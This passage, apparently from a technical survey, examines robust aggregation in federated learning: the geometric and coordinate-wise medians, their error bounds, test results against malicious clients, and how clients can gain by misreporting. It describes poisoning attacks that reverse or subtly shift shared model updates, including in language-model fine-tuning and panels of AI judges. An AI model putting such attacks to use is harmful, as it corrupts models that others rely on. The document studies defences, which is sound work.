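By this measure, there is no such trade-off. On a line, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median are both the ordinary median. For a rule that treats each coordinate separately, any κ that holds for single numbers also holds for vectors, because squared distances and variances both add up over the coordinates. The coordinate-wise median therefore has the same true coefficient as the ordinary median. The geometric median's true coefficient can't be smaller, because its guarantee must also cover reports that lie on a line.

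For an odd number of clients n, the ordinary median's true coefficient is (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1). In the worst case, (n − 1)/2 honest clients report 0 and all other clients, honest or not, report 1. The median is then 1, and its squared distance from the honest average is the honest variance times this coefficient. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality shows that no other set of reports gives a larger ratio. For the coordinate-wise median, the entries 5.0 and 12.0 in the table could therefore be lowered to 1.2 and 2.4. The geometric median's true coefficient lies between these values and the ones in the table.

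A server that chooses the coordinate-wise median because it is strategyproof gives up none of the protection that κ measures. But the coordinate-wise median still depends on the choice of axes and can land outside the convex hull of the reports, and κ reflects neither drawback. κ is also a worst-case measure, so a particular attack may hurt one median more than the other.

The trimmed mean has a better κ but is not strategyproof. It averages the middle values, so a client whose value is among them can shift the result by exaggerating.

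### The median without an attacker

Robust rules introduce some error even when everyone is honest, because the median of the honest reports is usually not their average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a bound on this error from the statistician Stanislav Minsker. The distance between the average and either median is at most the square root of the total variance (the sum of the variances of all coordinates).

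The distance from the geometric median to the average of the reports is at most the square root of the total variance. The vector from the median to the average is the average of the vectors from the median to the reports, so its length is at most the mean distance from the median to the reports. Because the median minimises the mean distance to the reports, that distance is at most the mean distance from the average to the reports. This is at most the root-mean-square distance from the average to the reports, which equals the square root of the total variance.

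The gap between the average and the median can come close to this limit. If 60 clinics report 0 and 40 report 1, the average is 0.4 and the median is 0, so the gap is 0.4, while the limit is 0.49. The median does not reflect the reports of the 40 honest clinics, which is a serious problem if they are the ones with unusual patients.

The gap between the mean and the geometric median may be much smaller when there are many coordinates. In *On the distance between mean and geometric median in high dimensions*, Schwank and Drton (2025) studied random vectors in which each coordinate depends only on a fixed number of its neighbours. They proved that for these vectors the gap shrinks like 1/√p, where p is the number of coordinates, while Minsker's bound grows like √p. When a distance combines many nearly independent coordinates, chance variations cancel out, so all reports are at about the same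 distance from the median. Dividing each report's deviation by its distance, as the geometric median does, therefore gives nearly the same result as the mean. The remaining gap comes mainly from skewness, which means that one tail of the distribution is longer than the other.

Schwank and Drton explain that this result doesn't apply when some reports are malicious in every coordinate, so it doesn't show that the geometric median shares the average's weaknesses against them. A malicious client's values are all bad together, which makes the coordinates strongly related. The same is true when honest clients fall into distinct groups. If clinics with elderly patients differ from the others in thousands of coordinates at once, the coordinates depend on one another and the gap between the geometric median and the average need not shrink.

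### Why no rule can remove the effect of heterogeneity

Every aggregation rule has κ ≥ f/(n − 2f). Suppose 90 clinics report 0 and 10 report 1, and the server knows that 10 of the 100 are malicious. If the clinics that report 1 are lying, the honest clinics all report 0, and a robust rule has to return 0. If instead the clinics that report 1 are honest and have unusual patients, while 10 of those that report 0 are lying, the honest average is 10/90, or about 0.11. The server sees the same reports in both cases, so a robust rule also returns 0 in the second case and is off by about 0.11. The square of that error is 1/8 of the variance of the honest reports, which equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 100 and f = 10.

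The same ambiguity limits training as a whole. Allouah and colleagues restate an earlier result that, when f of the n clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of (f/n)G², however many rounds it runs. The trimmed mean matches this limit up to a constant factor as long as the malicious share isn't close to one half, but the medians and Krum don't.

Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the same number G limits how much honest clients disagree, whatever the model. In least-squares regression, their disagreement can keep growing as the model moves away from the best one. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore allow the variance among honest gradients to be as large as G² + B²‖∇‖², where ∇ is the average honest gradient, and they show that the breakdown point then falls below one half.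 *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) quotes a minimum error, for any algorithm, on the order of fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f). The denominator reaches zero when the malicious share is 1/(2 + B²), which is one half if B is 0 and one third if B is 1.

The same work proves that robust training can end with an error of order κG²/(1 − κB²), and that no better bound can be proved from κ alone. Its proof constructs an artificial rule that errs as much as κ permits, always in the same direction, so that training drifts towards the wrong objective. The geometric median may well perform better than this rule, but the formula gives a guarantee only if κB² is below 1. For 10 attackers among 101 clients, the geometric median's proven value of κ is 5, so B² has to be below 0.2.

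### Averaging before aggregating

If honest reports were closer together, attackers would find it harder to disguise malicious reports as honest ones. One way to bring honest reports closer is to average some of the reports before the server applies the robust rule.

In *bucketing*, the server randomly divides the reports into small groups, averages each group, and takes, say, the geometric median of the averages. The approach comes from the statistical method median of means, which *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) credits with renewing interest in the geometric median. Averaging in pairs roughly halves the variance of the honest reports, but one malicious report corrupts its whole group's average. With 10 malicious clients among 100, up to 20% of the pairs are bad. With 30, slightly more than half of the pairs contain a malicious report on average,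 and the geometric median no longer provides protection. Allouah and colleagues also object to the randomness because an unlucky division can be much worse than the average one.

Their alternative, *nearest-neighbour mixing*, involves no chance. The server replaces every report with the average of the n − f reports closest to it, itself included, and then applies the robust rule. They proved that this turns a coefficient κ into at most

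8f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

Since f/n appears as a factor, mixing gives even the medians and Krum the best possible order of error, but the constant 8 matters in practice. For the geometric median with 101 clients, mixing lowers the proven bound from 4.1 to 0.41 with one malicious client and from 4.5 to 2.3 with five. With ten, the bound rises from 5.0 to 5.3, so the theorem no longer shows a benefit, although mixing may still help because these are only upper bounds.

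Mixing has two other drawbacks. The server must compare every pair of reports, which rules out the simple form of secure aggregation that RFA uses. The coordinate-wise median also stops being strategyproof after mixing, even when each report is a single number. Suppose three clients want 0, 1 and 3, and the server allows for one malicious client, so it averages each report with its nearest neighbour. If all three report honestly, the averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 2, with a median of 0.5. If the client that wants 1 reports 1.4 instead, the averages become 0.7, 0.7 and 2.2, and the median moves to 0.7, which is closer to that client's target.

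### Averaging over time

Even honest clients with identical data send different vectors, because in practice each client computes its gradient from a small random sample of its data. With *momentum*, each client instead sends a running average, which is β times its previous vector plus 1 − β times its new gradient. With β = 0.9 and a model that changes slowly, averaging reduces the variance of the sampling noise by a factor of about 19.

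Allouah and colleagues proved that, with momentum and suitable step sizes, the part of the expected error that comes from sampling noise vanishes as training goes on. A heterogeneity term proportional to κG² remains. Momentum can't reduce it, because a clinic with unusual patients has them in every round. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which analyzes a newer momentum-based training method, also found that momentum damps the noise but that no choice of step size or momentum removes the heterogeneity term from its error bound.

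More data per client has a similar effect. In *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches*, Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026) determined the best possible error for estimating an average when many users each hold a batch of samples and some of the users are malicious. The malicious users' influence falls with the square root of the batch size, because larger batches bring the honest users' averages closer together. The part of the error due to heterogeneity doesn't depend on the batch size.

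Changing what the clients learn together can reduce that term. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), clients share only the part of the model that turns raw inputs into useful features, and each fits its own final layer to its own data. As the shared part improves, the honest clients' gradients for it become more alike, even though their data remain different. The proof requires a rule whose κ is of order f/n, which the geometric median achieves only with mixing.

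## What happened when it was tested under attack

Researchers usually test an aggregation rule by simulating a federation in which some clients send malicious updates, then measuring the trained model's accuracy. The simulated attackers all want to damage the model, so the tests measure protection against sabotage but not whether a client can benefit by misreporting to get a model it prefers. Such misreporting might also hardly change the overall accuracy, for example if a hospital skewed a shared model towards its own elderly patients.

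### The 2019 experiments

Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA in 2019 on two datasets that divide naturally among people. They trained a linear model and a convolutional network on EMNIST, which contains images of handwritten letters and digits. Each of 1,000 simulated devices held one writer's images. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, on the complete works of Shakespeare to predict the next character from the previous 20. Each of 628 devices held the lines of one role, such as Brutus.

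In one set of tests, devices with up to a quarter of the total weight trained honestly on corrupted data, either image negatives or reversed text, with the labels unchanged. The geometric median gave the linear model better accuracy than averaging did, but it made no difference to the LSTM. For the convolutional network, the two rules performed similarly according to the main text, but averaging did better according to the supplement. RFA had not finished converging on that network when its communication budget ran out, which may account for some of the gap.

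In the other tests, the corrupted devices had access to what the other devices would send and set their own parameters so that the average became the negative of what it should have been. RFA converged in every setting. Averaging diverged in every setting except the LSTM with 1% corruption, where only about one round in twenty included a corrupted device.

The geometric median is very well suited to resisting this attack. To reverse the average, devices with a quarter of the weight have to send roughly −7 times the honest parameters, and devices with 1% have to send roughly −199 times. A report's pull on the geometric median doesn't grow with its distance, so most of that exaggeration has no effect. Pillutla and colleagues say they designed the attack to hurt averaging.

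### Malicious updates that look honest

An attacker who expects a robust rule can keep malicious updates within the spread of the honest ones, where they look like they came from a client with slightly unusual data. The server can't reject them without also rejecting honest clients.

One such update does little harm, but the attackers can push in the same direction every round, while random errors in the honest updates largely cancel over time. A hundred equal steps typically end about ten steps from the start if their directions are random, and a hundred steps away if they all go the same way. The honest clients' updates pull the model back as it gets worse, but not always enough to offset the attack.

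The geometric median has an additional weakness, because reports near the centre can have a lot of influence on it. Suppose 15 honest clients send equally long updates that are all at right angles to one another, and five broken clients send only zeros. The honest updates pull the median away from zero with a combined force of √15, or about 3.9. The five reports at zero can keep the median there against a force of up to 5, so it is exactly zero and the model learns nothing that round. Averaging would still move the model by 75% of the honest average. Five malicious clients could instead agree to send a point slightly worse than zero, and the median would land there.

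It is plausible to assume that honest updates are at right angles to each other. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) measured the angles between honest updates in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*. When clients sent single gradients, the angles varied widely and many pairs pointed in partly opposite directions, even when all clients had similar data. Updates agreed closely only when clients had similar data and took many local steps before reporting.

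### Comparisons with other rules

Li and colleagues compared averaging with eight robust rules in a federation of 20 clients, five of them malicious. In one series of tests, the clients trained a model to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, taking 50 local steps in each of 600 rounds. The data were split either at random or so unevenly that every client lacked some classes.

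In the six attacks, malicious clients added random noise, reversed their gradients, trained on false labels, sent a weak or a strong reversal of the honest clients' average, or shifted their updates slightly while staying within the spread of the honest updates. The table shows percent accuracy without an attack and averaged over the six attacks. Guessing would score 10%.

| Rule | Similar data, no attack | Similar data, attacked | Different data, no attack | Different data, attacked |
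|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 80.2 | 42.3 | 63.4 | 32.9 |
| Geometric median | 72.9 | 58.5 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Krum | 72.0 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 25.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.7 | 72.5 | 57.6 | 37.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.8 | 71.4 | 63.0 | 39.7 |
| ClippedClustering | 79.7 | 75.8 | 62.5 | 44.1 |

Li and colleagues proposed their own rule, ClippedClustering. It shortens unusually long updates, groups the updates by direction and averages the largest group.

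When clients had similar data, the geometric median did much better than averaging against crude attacks but much worse against a subtle one. Under the strong reversal, its accuracy was 69.8%, while averaging did no better than guessing. Under the weak reversal, its accuracy was 49.8%, while averaging still reached 76.2% because the malicious updates were too short to change the direction of the average. Even with only one malicious client among the 20, the weak reversal lowered the geometric median's accuracy by about ten points.

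When clients held very different data, the geometric median did worse than averaging even without an attack. On handwritten digits, it reached 46.6% accuracy when every client was honest, but 96.4% when five clients sent updates with a small shift hidden within the honest spread. This is probably because the five attackers all sent the same vector, which was close to the honest average and kept the median near it, while the shift was too small to do much damage on this easy task. The attack thus made the geometric median behave more like averaging, which reached 96.9%.

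These low scores may be partly due to how the geometric median was computed. On digits with similar data and no attack, averaging reached 98.1%, while the geometric median and Krum each reached 95.2%. Krum uses only one client's update per round, so some loss is expected. An exact geometric median should lose much less, because it lies close to the average when the updates scatter evenly around the average. Li and colleagues suggest that the geometric median tends to select a single update. That isn't true in general, so their program may have returned the update with the smallest total distance to the others instead of computing the exact median.

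The hidden shift did more harm when clients sent single gradients. On photographs, with similar data across clients, it reduced averaging and the coordinate-wise median to guessing, and the geometric median to 26.2% accuracy. It had done almost no harm when clients took 50 local steps. Computing each gradient from more images made honest clients' gradients vary less and helped several rules. But even when clients used all their images for every gradient, only ClippedClustering reached an acceptable accuracy.

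In *FedSECA*, Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024) tested RFA in much smaller federations, with two malicious clients in each. They used photographs split unevenly among five clients, satellite images split by region among seven, and images of skin lesions split by hospital among six. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is more informative than accuracy when some classes are rare. Each entry in the table gives the score without an attack, then the average over seven attacks.

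| Data | Malicious clients | Averaging | RFA | FedSECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 2 of 5 | 0.88 → 0.24 | 0.88 → 0.41 | 0.81 → 0.77 |
| Satellite images | 2 of 7 | 0.98 → 0.54 | 0.97 → 0.53 | 0.97 → 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 2 of 6 | 0.77 → 0.39 | 0.67 → 0.30 | 0.51 → 0.52 |

Without an attack, RFA matched averaging on two of the three datasets, so the geometric median can still work well under moderate heterogeneity. Under attack, RFA had a clear advantage only on the photographs. Two attacks that compute the malicious updates from the honest ones reduced its score to 0.08 or less on every dataset.

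RFA also collapsed on the satellite and skin images when the malicious clients sent updates of very large magnitude, an attack that an exact geometric median should resist. This may be because the server made too few passes to correct a starting guess that the malicious updates had pulled far off.

FedSECA, the rule Benjamin and colleagues proposed, takes a vote on whether each parameter should go up or down, limits the size of the updates, and averages only the values that agree with the vote. It held up far better than RFA under attack, but on the skin images with no attack it scored 0.51, compared with 0.77 for averaging. It is also slow with many clients. For 256 clients and a model with 11.2 million parameters, one aggregation took more than two hours on an ordinary processor, while RFA took 49 seconds and averaging took 12.

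### Fine-tuning language models

*FedEAT* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric median in federated fine-tuning of language models, in which clients adapt an existing model to their own data and share the changes. Each client also trains on inputs that it has distorted to make the model fail.

Pang and colleagues cite the threat of malicious clients as a reason to use the geometric median, but they report no tests with malicious clients. They measured how often a model misclassified a text after its wording was altered, having classified the original correctly. To isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, they also fine-tuned four models with the geometric median and no distorted inputs. With the geometric median instead of averaging, the failure rate fell from 10.9% to 10.8% for Gemma, from 25.9% to 25.6% for Phi-3-mini and from 17.6% to 16.9% for Zephyr-7B, but rose from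 15.0% to 17.0% for Mistral-7B.

The results don't support the paper's conclusion that robust aggregation still works for federated language models. The improvements are tiny, and Gemma's average is hardly meaningful because the model answered "yes" to every question in three of the four tasks. More importantly, a finished model's resistance to altered wording is weak evidence of what would happen if a client sent a malicious update during fine-tuning.

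### Combining predictions instead of updates

Clients can also cooperate without training a shared model. Each client keeps its own model, the server sends every client the same input, and each returns a vector of probabilities, one for each possible answer. The server combines these vectors and picks the most probable answer. In *Robust Federated Inference*, Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement with 17 clients, four of them malicious, on two sets of photographs and a set of news articles.

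The geometric median was no better than averaging against the strongest attack on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the geometric median had an accuracy of 25.4% and averaging had 24.6%. The scores were 39.0% and 39.3% on the 100-class version of that dataset, and 52.6% and 54.9% on the news articles. These differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The geometric median did help against some milder attacks. In one test with 100 classes, ten clients and three attackers, it scored 62.6% and averaging scored 42.5%.

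Averaging clients' predicted probabilities is much less fragile than averaging their training updates, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. One of 17 clients can change the average probability of an answer by at most 1/17, so the geometric median's main advantage largely disappears. Neither averaging nor the geometric median protects close decisions. If the honest average gives one answer a probability of 0.50 and another 0.49, a very small error is enough to change the outcome.

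Dhasade and colleagues got better results from a small neural network that they trained to combine the predictions while simulated attackers tried to mislead it. In the worst case, it reached 48.2%, 49.6% and 77.5% on the three datasets. The server needs its own labelled data to train the network, so they reserved a tenth of the training data.

### Panels of language-model judges

Developers often use language models to grade the answers of other language models, and some average the scores of several such judges. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) replaced the average with the geometric median. Each judge gives an answer a vector of scores for qualities such as helpfulness, and the combined score should be close to a reference score. They formed three-judge panels from a pool of 13 and replaced a random share of the scores with bad ones.

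The geometric median's advantage over averaging depended heavily on the type of false score. When random combinations of the highest and lowest marks replaced 30% of the judges' scores, one panel's typical error was 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with averaging, on a scale from 0 to 4. When 40% of the scores were false and could be arbitrarily large, the error was 9.2 with the geometric median and about 4,951 with averaging.

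A result with an error of 9.2 on a five-point scale is still useless. A panel of three can outvote only one bad judge, and when 40% of judges are bad, 35% of panels have at least two bad judges. Under either rule, the server could avoid most of these errors by rejecting scores that are off the scale.

Acharya and colleagues also counted natural failures, in which a judge's answer was so badly formatted that the program reading it recorded zeros. This happened in an average of 0.59% of cases on one benchmark and 3.38% on another, though the smallest judge failed in 33% of cases on the second. In their tests with artificial zeros, the two rules differed little. The program can also detect when it has failed to read an answer, so it could leave that judge out.

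The geometric median is therefore most useful against scores that are wrong but look valid, though it is harder to determine how often judges produce them. Without added corruption, it was only slightly less accurate than averaging, with an error usually about 1% higher and at most 6.4% higher. The coordinate-wise median did about as well as the geometric median except against the random combinations of extreme marks.

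### How many attackers are realistic?

Most of these tests assume that between a quarter and two fifths of the clients are malicious, which is conceivable in a small federation. If six hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is already 17% of the clients. Benjamin and colleagues mention two plausible attackers, a competitor that wants to spoil the project and an outsider who alters updates on their way to the server.

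Li and colleagues describe a dispute over how many clients an attacker can control when the clients are phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that attackers can usually compromise only a tiny share of the genuine devices, such as 0.01%, because hacking many at once is expensive. Cao and Gong replied that attackers can instead add fake clients that run on simulators or hijacked machines.

A training round with 6,500 phones would include 0.65 compromised phones on average if 0.01% of all phones were compromised, and 1,625 if a quarter were. At 0.01%, a server that limits the length of every update could probably keep averaging the updates, because one phone would have only a 6,500th of the influence. Whether the geometric median is worth using for a phone keyboard therefore depends largely on how well the operator can keep fake clients out.

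Pillutla and colleagues made RFA available in 2019 in TensorFlow Federated, an open-source library for federated learning. That makes the method easy to try, but it isn't evidence that a deployed product relies on it.

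## Why misreporting can pay under the geometric median

Unlike the attackers in those tests, a strategic client only wants to move the aggregate closer to its own target vector. It can benefit from a shift much smaller than the ones that robustness guarantees rule out, so those guarantees don't remove the incentive to misreport.

### Measuring what a lie is worth

Consider one client with target t, and suppose that the reports of the V other clients are fixed. Let F(s) be the aggregate when this client reports s. If the client is honest, it reports t, and the result misses its target by ‖F(t) − t‖. El-Mhamdi and colleagues define the strategic gain as this distance divided by the smallest distance the client can obtain with any report:

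gain = ‖F(t) − t‖ / minₛ ‖F(s) − t‖.

A gain of 1 means that lying doesn't help. If the best lie cuts the distance from 10 to 8, the gain is 1.25. A rule is α-strategyproof if

‖F(t) − t‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖F(s) − t‖

for every target t, every report s and every combination of reports from the others. With α = 0, this is strategyproofness, and no client ever gains by lying. The average isn't α-strategyproof for any α, because a client can always make it equal t exactly, while an honest report usually misses.

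There are practical reasons to settle for a small α. Lubin and Parkes (2012) point out in *Approximate Strategyproofness* that mechanisms used in practice often have to relax strict incentive constraints. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that a client who lies has to find out what the others will report, compute its best response, and risk being exposed. If the gain from lying is small, honesty may be the better choice even under a rule that isn't strategyproof.

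### A lie that works with three clients

Kim and Roush proved in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (1984) that, among rules in the plane that treat all clients alike and whose results change continuously with the reports, only one family is strategyproof. Each rule in this family fixes a pair of axes and takes the median along each, sometimes after adding a few fictitious reports that never change. Every coordinate of the result is therefore a coordinate of some report, real or fictitious. The geometric median doesn't belong to this family. For three reports at the corners of an equilateral triangle, it is the triangle's centre, and the triangle can be tilted so that the centre shares no coordinate with any corner. Some client must therefore sometimes gain by lying under the geometric median.

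In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, one client reports (0, 0), another reports a point very far to the right, and a third has its target straight above the first, say at (0, 2). In the picture of the ring and ropes, each report pulls the ring with one unit of force. Three unit forces cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart. The distant report always pulls to the right, so the other two must pull to the upper left and lower left, each at 60 degrees to the horizontal.

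If the third client is honest, the ring comes to rest at (0.58, 1), 1.155 from the client's target. If the client reports (0, 3) instead, the ring comes to rest at (0.87, 1.5), exactly 1 from the target. The gain, measured as the ratio of the first distance to the second, is 2/√3, or about 1.155.

Whatever height h the third client reports, the median lies at height h/2 on the line that rises from (0, 0) at 60 degrees. Raising the report from 2 to 3 moves the median up by 0.5, which the client wants, and to the right by 0.29, which it doesn't want. Misreporting pays at first because the upward movement brings the median closer to the client's target by more than the rightward movement takes it away. At h = 4, the median is again 1.155 from the target, the same distance as under an honest report, and any higher report leaves the client worse off than honesty.

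These numbers are for the limit where the second client is infinitely far away. With that client at (1000, 0), the medians shift by only a few thousandths.

The lie hurts the client at (0, 0) more than it helps the liar. That client's distance from the result grows from 1.15 to 1.73, while the liar's shrinks by only 0.15. The distant client also benefits slightly because the median moves to the right, but the total distance necessarily rises, since the median of the honest reports already minimised it.

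### The achievable set

Whether a client can gain by misreporting depends on which results its report could produce. These results form its achievable set. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, for the geometric median, this set consists of the points where the other clients' total pull is at most one unit.

The client can hold the ring at a point only if the other clients' combined pull there is at most one unit, because its own rope pulls with no more than one unit of force. In that case, the client can do so by reporting the point itself, since a report directly under the ring can resist a force of up to one unit in any direction.

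A client can therefore obtain any result in its achievable set by reporting that result. In the example, the third client could have reported (0.87, 1.5) instead of (0, 3), with the same effect. A lie can help the client without looking extreme, so a server can't rely on catching it by rejecting unusually long vectors.

Economists call this set the option set. As Jia explains, a strategyproof rule must always return the point in the set nearest to the client's report. If another point in the set were closer to the client's target, the client would lie to get it.

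The geometric median passes this test when the target is inside the set, since honest reporting then gives the client exactly what it wants. It can fail when the target is outside. An honest client pulls straight towards its target, and the ring stops where that pull balances the others. At the point of the set nearest to the target, the line to the target must meet the edge of the set at a right angle, but the balance of forces does not guarantee a right angle where the ring stops.

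In the three-client example, the achievable set is a wedge that opens to the right from (0, 0), bounded by lines 60 degrees above and below the horizontal. The honest result and the result of the lie are both on the upper line. At the honest result, the client's pull is 30 degrees from the perpendicular to that line. Because this edge is straight, the gain is one divided by the cosine of that angle, or 1/cos 30° = 2/√3.

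If the achievable set were a circle centred on the other clients' median, and those clients resisted a push equally in every direction, the honest pull would always be perpendicular to the edge and lying would never help. The more elongated the set is, the larger the angle between the honest pull and the perpendicular can become.

### Why the relative gain has no limit

A client can't move the geometric median anywhere it likes, as it can the average, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the geometric median isn't α-strategyproof for any α. They construct cases where the set of points a client can move the median to becomes increasingly elongated.

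If the V other clients are split equally among the four points (−X, −1), (−X, 1), (X, −1) and (X, 1), where X is large, their median is (0, 0). Without the vertical offsets, the clients would form two equal groups at opposite ends of a line, and one extra client could put the median anywhere between them. The offsets make the median unique, but the left and right groups still pull in almost exactly opposite directions, so they hardly resist a horizontal push. They resist a vertical push much more strongly.

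Near the centre, their total pull on a ring at (x, y) has a strength of about

V√(x² + X⁴y²)/(1 + X²)^(3/2).

The achievable set consists of the points where this quantity is at most one. It is roughly an ellipse, X² times as wide as it is high. If X is 100 and there are a million other clients, it extends about 1 unit to the left and right of the centre but only 0.0001 units up and down.

Now give the extra client a target just outside this ellipse, near its right end, so that from the honest result the target lies in the direction (X, 1). The perpendicular to the ellipse at that point has the direction (1, X). The cosine of the angle between these directions is 2X/(1 + X²). If the target is so close that the edge looks straight from there, the gain approaches

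(1 + X²)/(2X),

which is about 50 for X = 100 and 500 for X = 1,000.

Suppose X is 100, and let d be the distance from the honest result to the target. The honest result is almost d to the left of the target and about 0.01d below it. By pulling upwards slightly less, the client can pull to the right slightly more. The others resist horizontal movement so weakly that this tiny change moves the result almost d to the right and lowers it by only 0.01d. The result is then almost directly below the target and about 0.02d away, which is a fiftieth of the original distance.

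The formal proof establishes a smaller gain, (1 + X²)/(8X), or 12.5 for X = 100. El-Mhamdi and colleagues have the client aim for a point about twice as far from its target as the nearest achievable point, which halves the gain but ensures that the chosen point lies inside the achievable set. They allow another factor of two because the set is only approximately an ellipse. The gain still grows without limit as X increases, so every proposed α fails for some X if there are enough other clients.

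### A large ratio can be a tiny distance

These gains are ratios of distances, so they can be large even when the distances are negligible. In the proof, the client's target is only V^(−3/2) from the honest result. With a million other clients, that is a billionth of a unit, while the clients disagree by 200 units. Lying moves the result about a billionth of a unit, which brings it fifty times closer to the target.

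The same ratio can mean a much larger saving in distance under a different rule. Fullerton, Hu and Plaxton (2025), in *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*, use this ratio to study where to put two facilities on a line when everyone uses the nearer one. They note that it closely parallels the "incentive ratio" in the theory of markets. If four people are at −100, 0, 0 and 101, a rule that minimises total distance puts the facilities at 0 and 101, so the person at −100 travels 100 units. If that person claims to be at −102, the rule puts the facilities at −102 and 0, and the journey shrinks to 2 units. The ratio is again 50, but this lie saves 98 units.

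Under the geometric median, the achievable set limits how much a client can gain by misreporting. The honest result and the result of any misreport are both in the set, so they are at most its width apart. By the triangle inequality, misreporting can't bring the result closer to the client's target by more than that width. This limit follows directly from the lemma El-Mhamdi and colleagues use to describe the set.

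The achievable set narrows as the federation grows. At a given distance from the other clients' median, their total pull on the ring is proportional to their number. If their reports keep the same smooth distribution, the distance at which this pull reaches one unit therefore shrinks like 1/V. For X = 100, the achievable set is about 2 units wide with a million other clients and 0.02 units wide with a hundred million. These widths are large for such big populations because the example has an almost perfect tie between two distant groups. One client could move the median much less if many reports were near it.

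Small federations don't have this protection. In the three-client example, the achievable set is about as large as the disagreement among the clients, and lying reduces the third client's distance from the geometric median by 13% compared with honest reporting. That client has more reason to lie than the one in the million-client example, even though the worst-case ratio is much larger there.

Even the ratio is usually modest in the example with a million clients. Suppose X is 100 and the extra client's target is (0.5, 0.5). Honest reporting gives a result of about (0.33, 0), at distance 0.53 from the target. By misreporting, the client can at best move the result to about (0.5, 0), at distance 0.50, so the ratio is only 1.06. The ratio exceeds 10 only if the target is very close to the edge of the ellipse and the client's honest pull is between about 0.06 and 5.7 degrees from the horizontal.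 El-Mhamdi and colleagues also observe that large gains require very precise targets, and they consider such strong incentives unlikely in practice.

The client also needs precise information about everyone else's reports, because they determine the edge of its achievable set. To improve on an honest result that misses by a billionth of a unit, it must know that edge to within less than a billionth. This information doesn't become easier to get as the distance shrinks, so the absolute gain is usually the better guide to whether a client would bother to lie.

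A small change in a model's parameters might matter a great deal for one hospital's predictions and not at all for another's. In the theory, a client cares only about the distance from the result to its target, and neither measure reflects how much a given distance matters to each client.

### Other measures of manipulability

Sui and Boutilier (2015), in *Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location*, bound the absolute gain from lying. They call a rule ε-strategyproof if no lie can reduce a participant's cost by more than ε. When cost is distance, no fixed ε works for the geometric median. Multiplying all coordinates in the three-client example by 1,000 raises the gain from 0.155 to 155. An absolute bound is therefore informative only with a limit on how far apart the clients are, or with a fixed distribution of reports as above.

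Sui and Boutilier give an example in which the relative gain from lying is bounded but the absolute gain isn't. It concerns groups that lie together under rules that choose each coordinate separately. In a version with four clients, their targets are (a, 0), (0, a), (a, a) and (a, a), and the rule takes the smallest value in each coordinate. Honest reports give (0, 0), but if all four clients report (a/2, a/2), the result is that point. The distance between target and result falls from a to 0.71a for the clients at (a, 0) and (0, a), and from 1.41a to 0.71a for the other two. The relative gains are 1.41 and 2 whatever a is, but the distance saved grows in proportion to a.

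This example is consistent with such rules being strategyproof, because strategyproofness only means that no client can gain by lying alone. None of the four clients could bring the result closer to its own target by changing only its own report.

*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) takes a newer approach and measures the benefit of lying in extra votes. It defines a voting rule's manipulation leverage as the number of extra copies of a voter's honest ballot needed to help that voter at least as much as the best lie would. Under Borda count, in which voters give each candidate points according to rank, the leverage is m − 2 for m candidates, however many people vote. Under several other rules, it grows with the number of voters.

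Berker and colleagues define their measure for elections in which voters rank a finite list of candidates, so their results don't cover reported vectors. But the question also makes sense for vectors. In the three-client example, one extra honest report at (0, 2) helps the client there more than any lie could. The two reports at (0, 2) can hold the ring with up to two units of force, and the other two clients pull with a combined force of only √2, so the median is exactly (0, 2).

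This comparison matters for federated learning because a client may be able to create fake clients. It would then have less need for a subtle lie, since it could send its honest vector twice. Even if a rule left clients nothing to gain by lying, they would still have an incentive to acquire more votes.

### Could misreporting feed on itself?

So far the other clients' reports have been held fixed. If many clients lie, each lie changes what the others can gain. El-Mhamdi and colleagues worry that this could start a vicious cycle.

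The argument is easiest to follow in the example with four groups. Suppose the clients are training a shared moderation model. The horizontal coordinate represents a question that divides them sharply, such as how to treat political posts, and the vertical one represents a minor question, such as how to treat spam. The client whose target is (0.5, 0.5) can get its best result by reporting (0.5, 0), as if it had no particular view on spam. One client can barely change the outcome on spam, so it does better to use all its influence on the question that divides the others.

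If many clients do this, their reports lie closer to a single line than their true targets do. This elongates each client's achievable set, which raises the largest possible relative gain. If all the reports in the example moved from (±100, ±1) to (±100, ±0.5), the largest gain would double from about 50 to about 100. Clients would then have even more reason to report only on the divisive question. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that they might eventually ignore every other dimension.

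El-Mhamdi and colleagues don't prove that repeated lying leads to such an outcome, and there are reasons to doubt that it always would.

The incentive to flatten one's report may be far too weak to start the cycle. In the same example with a million clients, a client whose target is (100, 1) would also do best to pull exactly horizontally, but this would bring the result only about 0.00005 units closer to its target, which is 100 units away. The largest possible gain may be 50, but almost none of the clients whose reports give the data its shape can gain nearly that much.

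The incentive to misreport is stronger in small federations. The three-client example shows what can happen when clients respond to each other. Suppose the client at (0, 0) learns that the third client reports (0, 3). Its best reply on the vertical axis is (0, −1.5). The third client then does best by reporting (0, 3.75), and the two keep adjusting their reports by smaller and smaller amounts. The reports approach (0, −2) and (0, 4), where neither client can gain by changing its report.

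The median is then (1.73, 1), which is 2 units from each of their targets, compared with 1.155 units if both had been honest. Both clients end up worse off, even though each lie helped the client that told it. The distant client benefits without lying, because the lines from the median to the other two reports always make 60-degree angles with the horizontal, so the median moves to the right as those reports move apart vertically.

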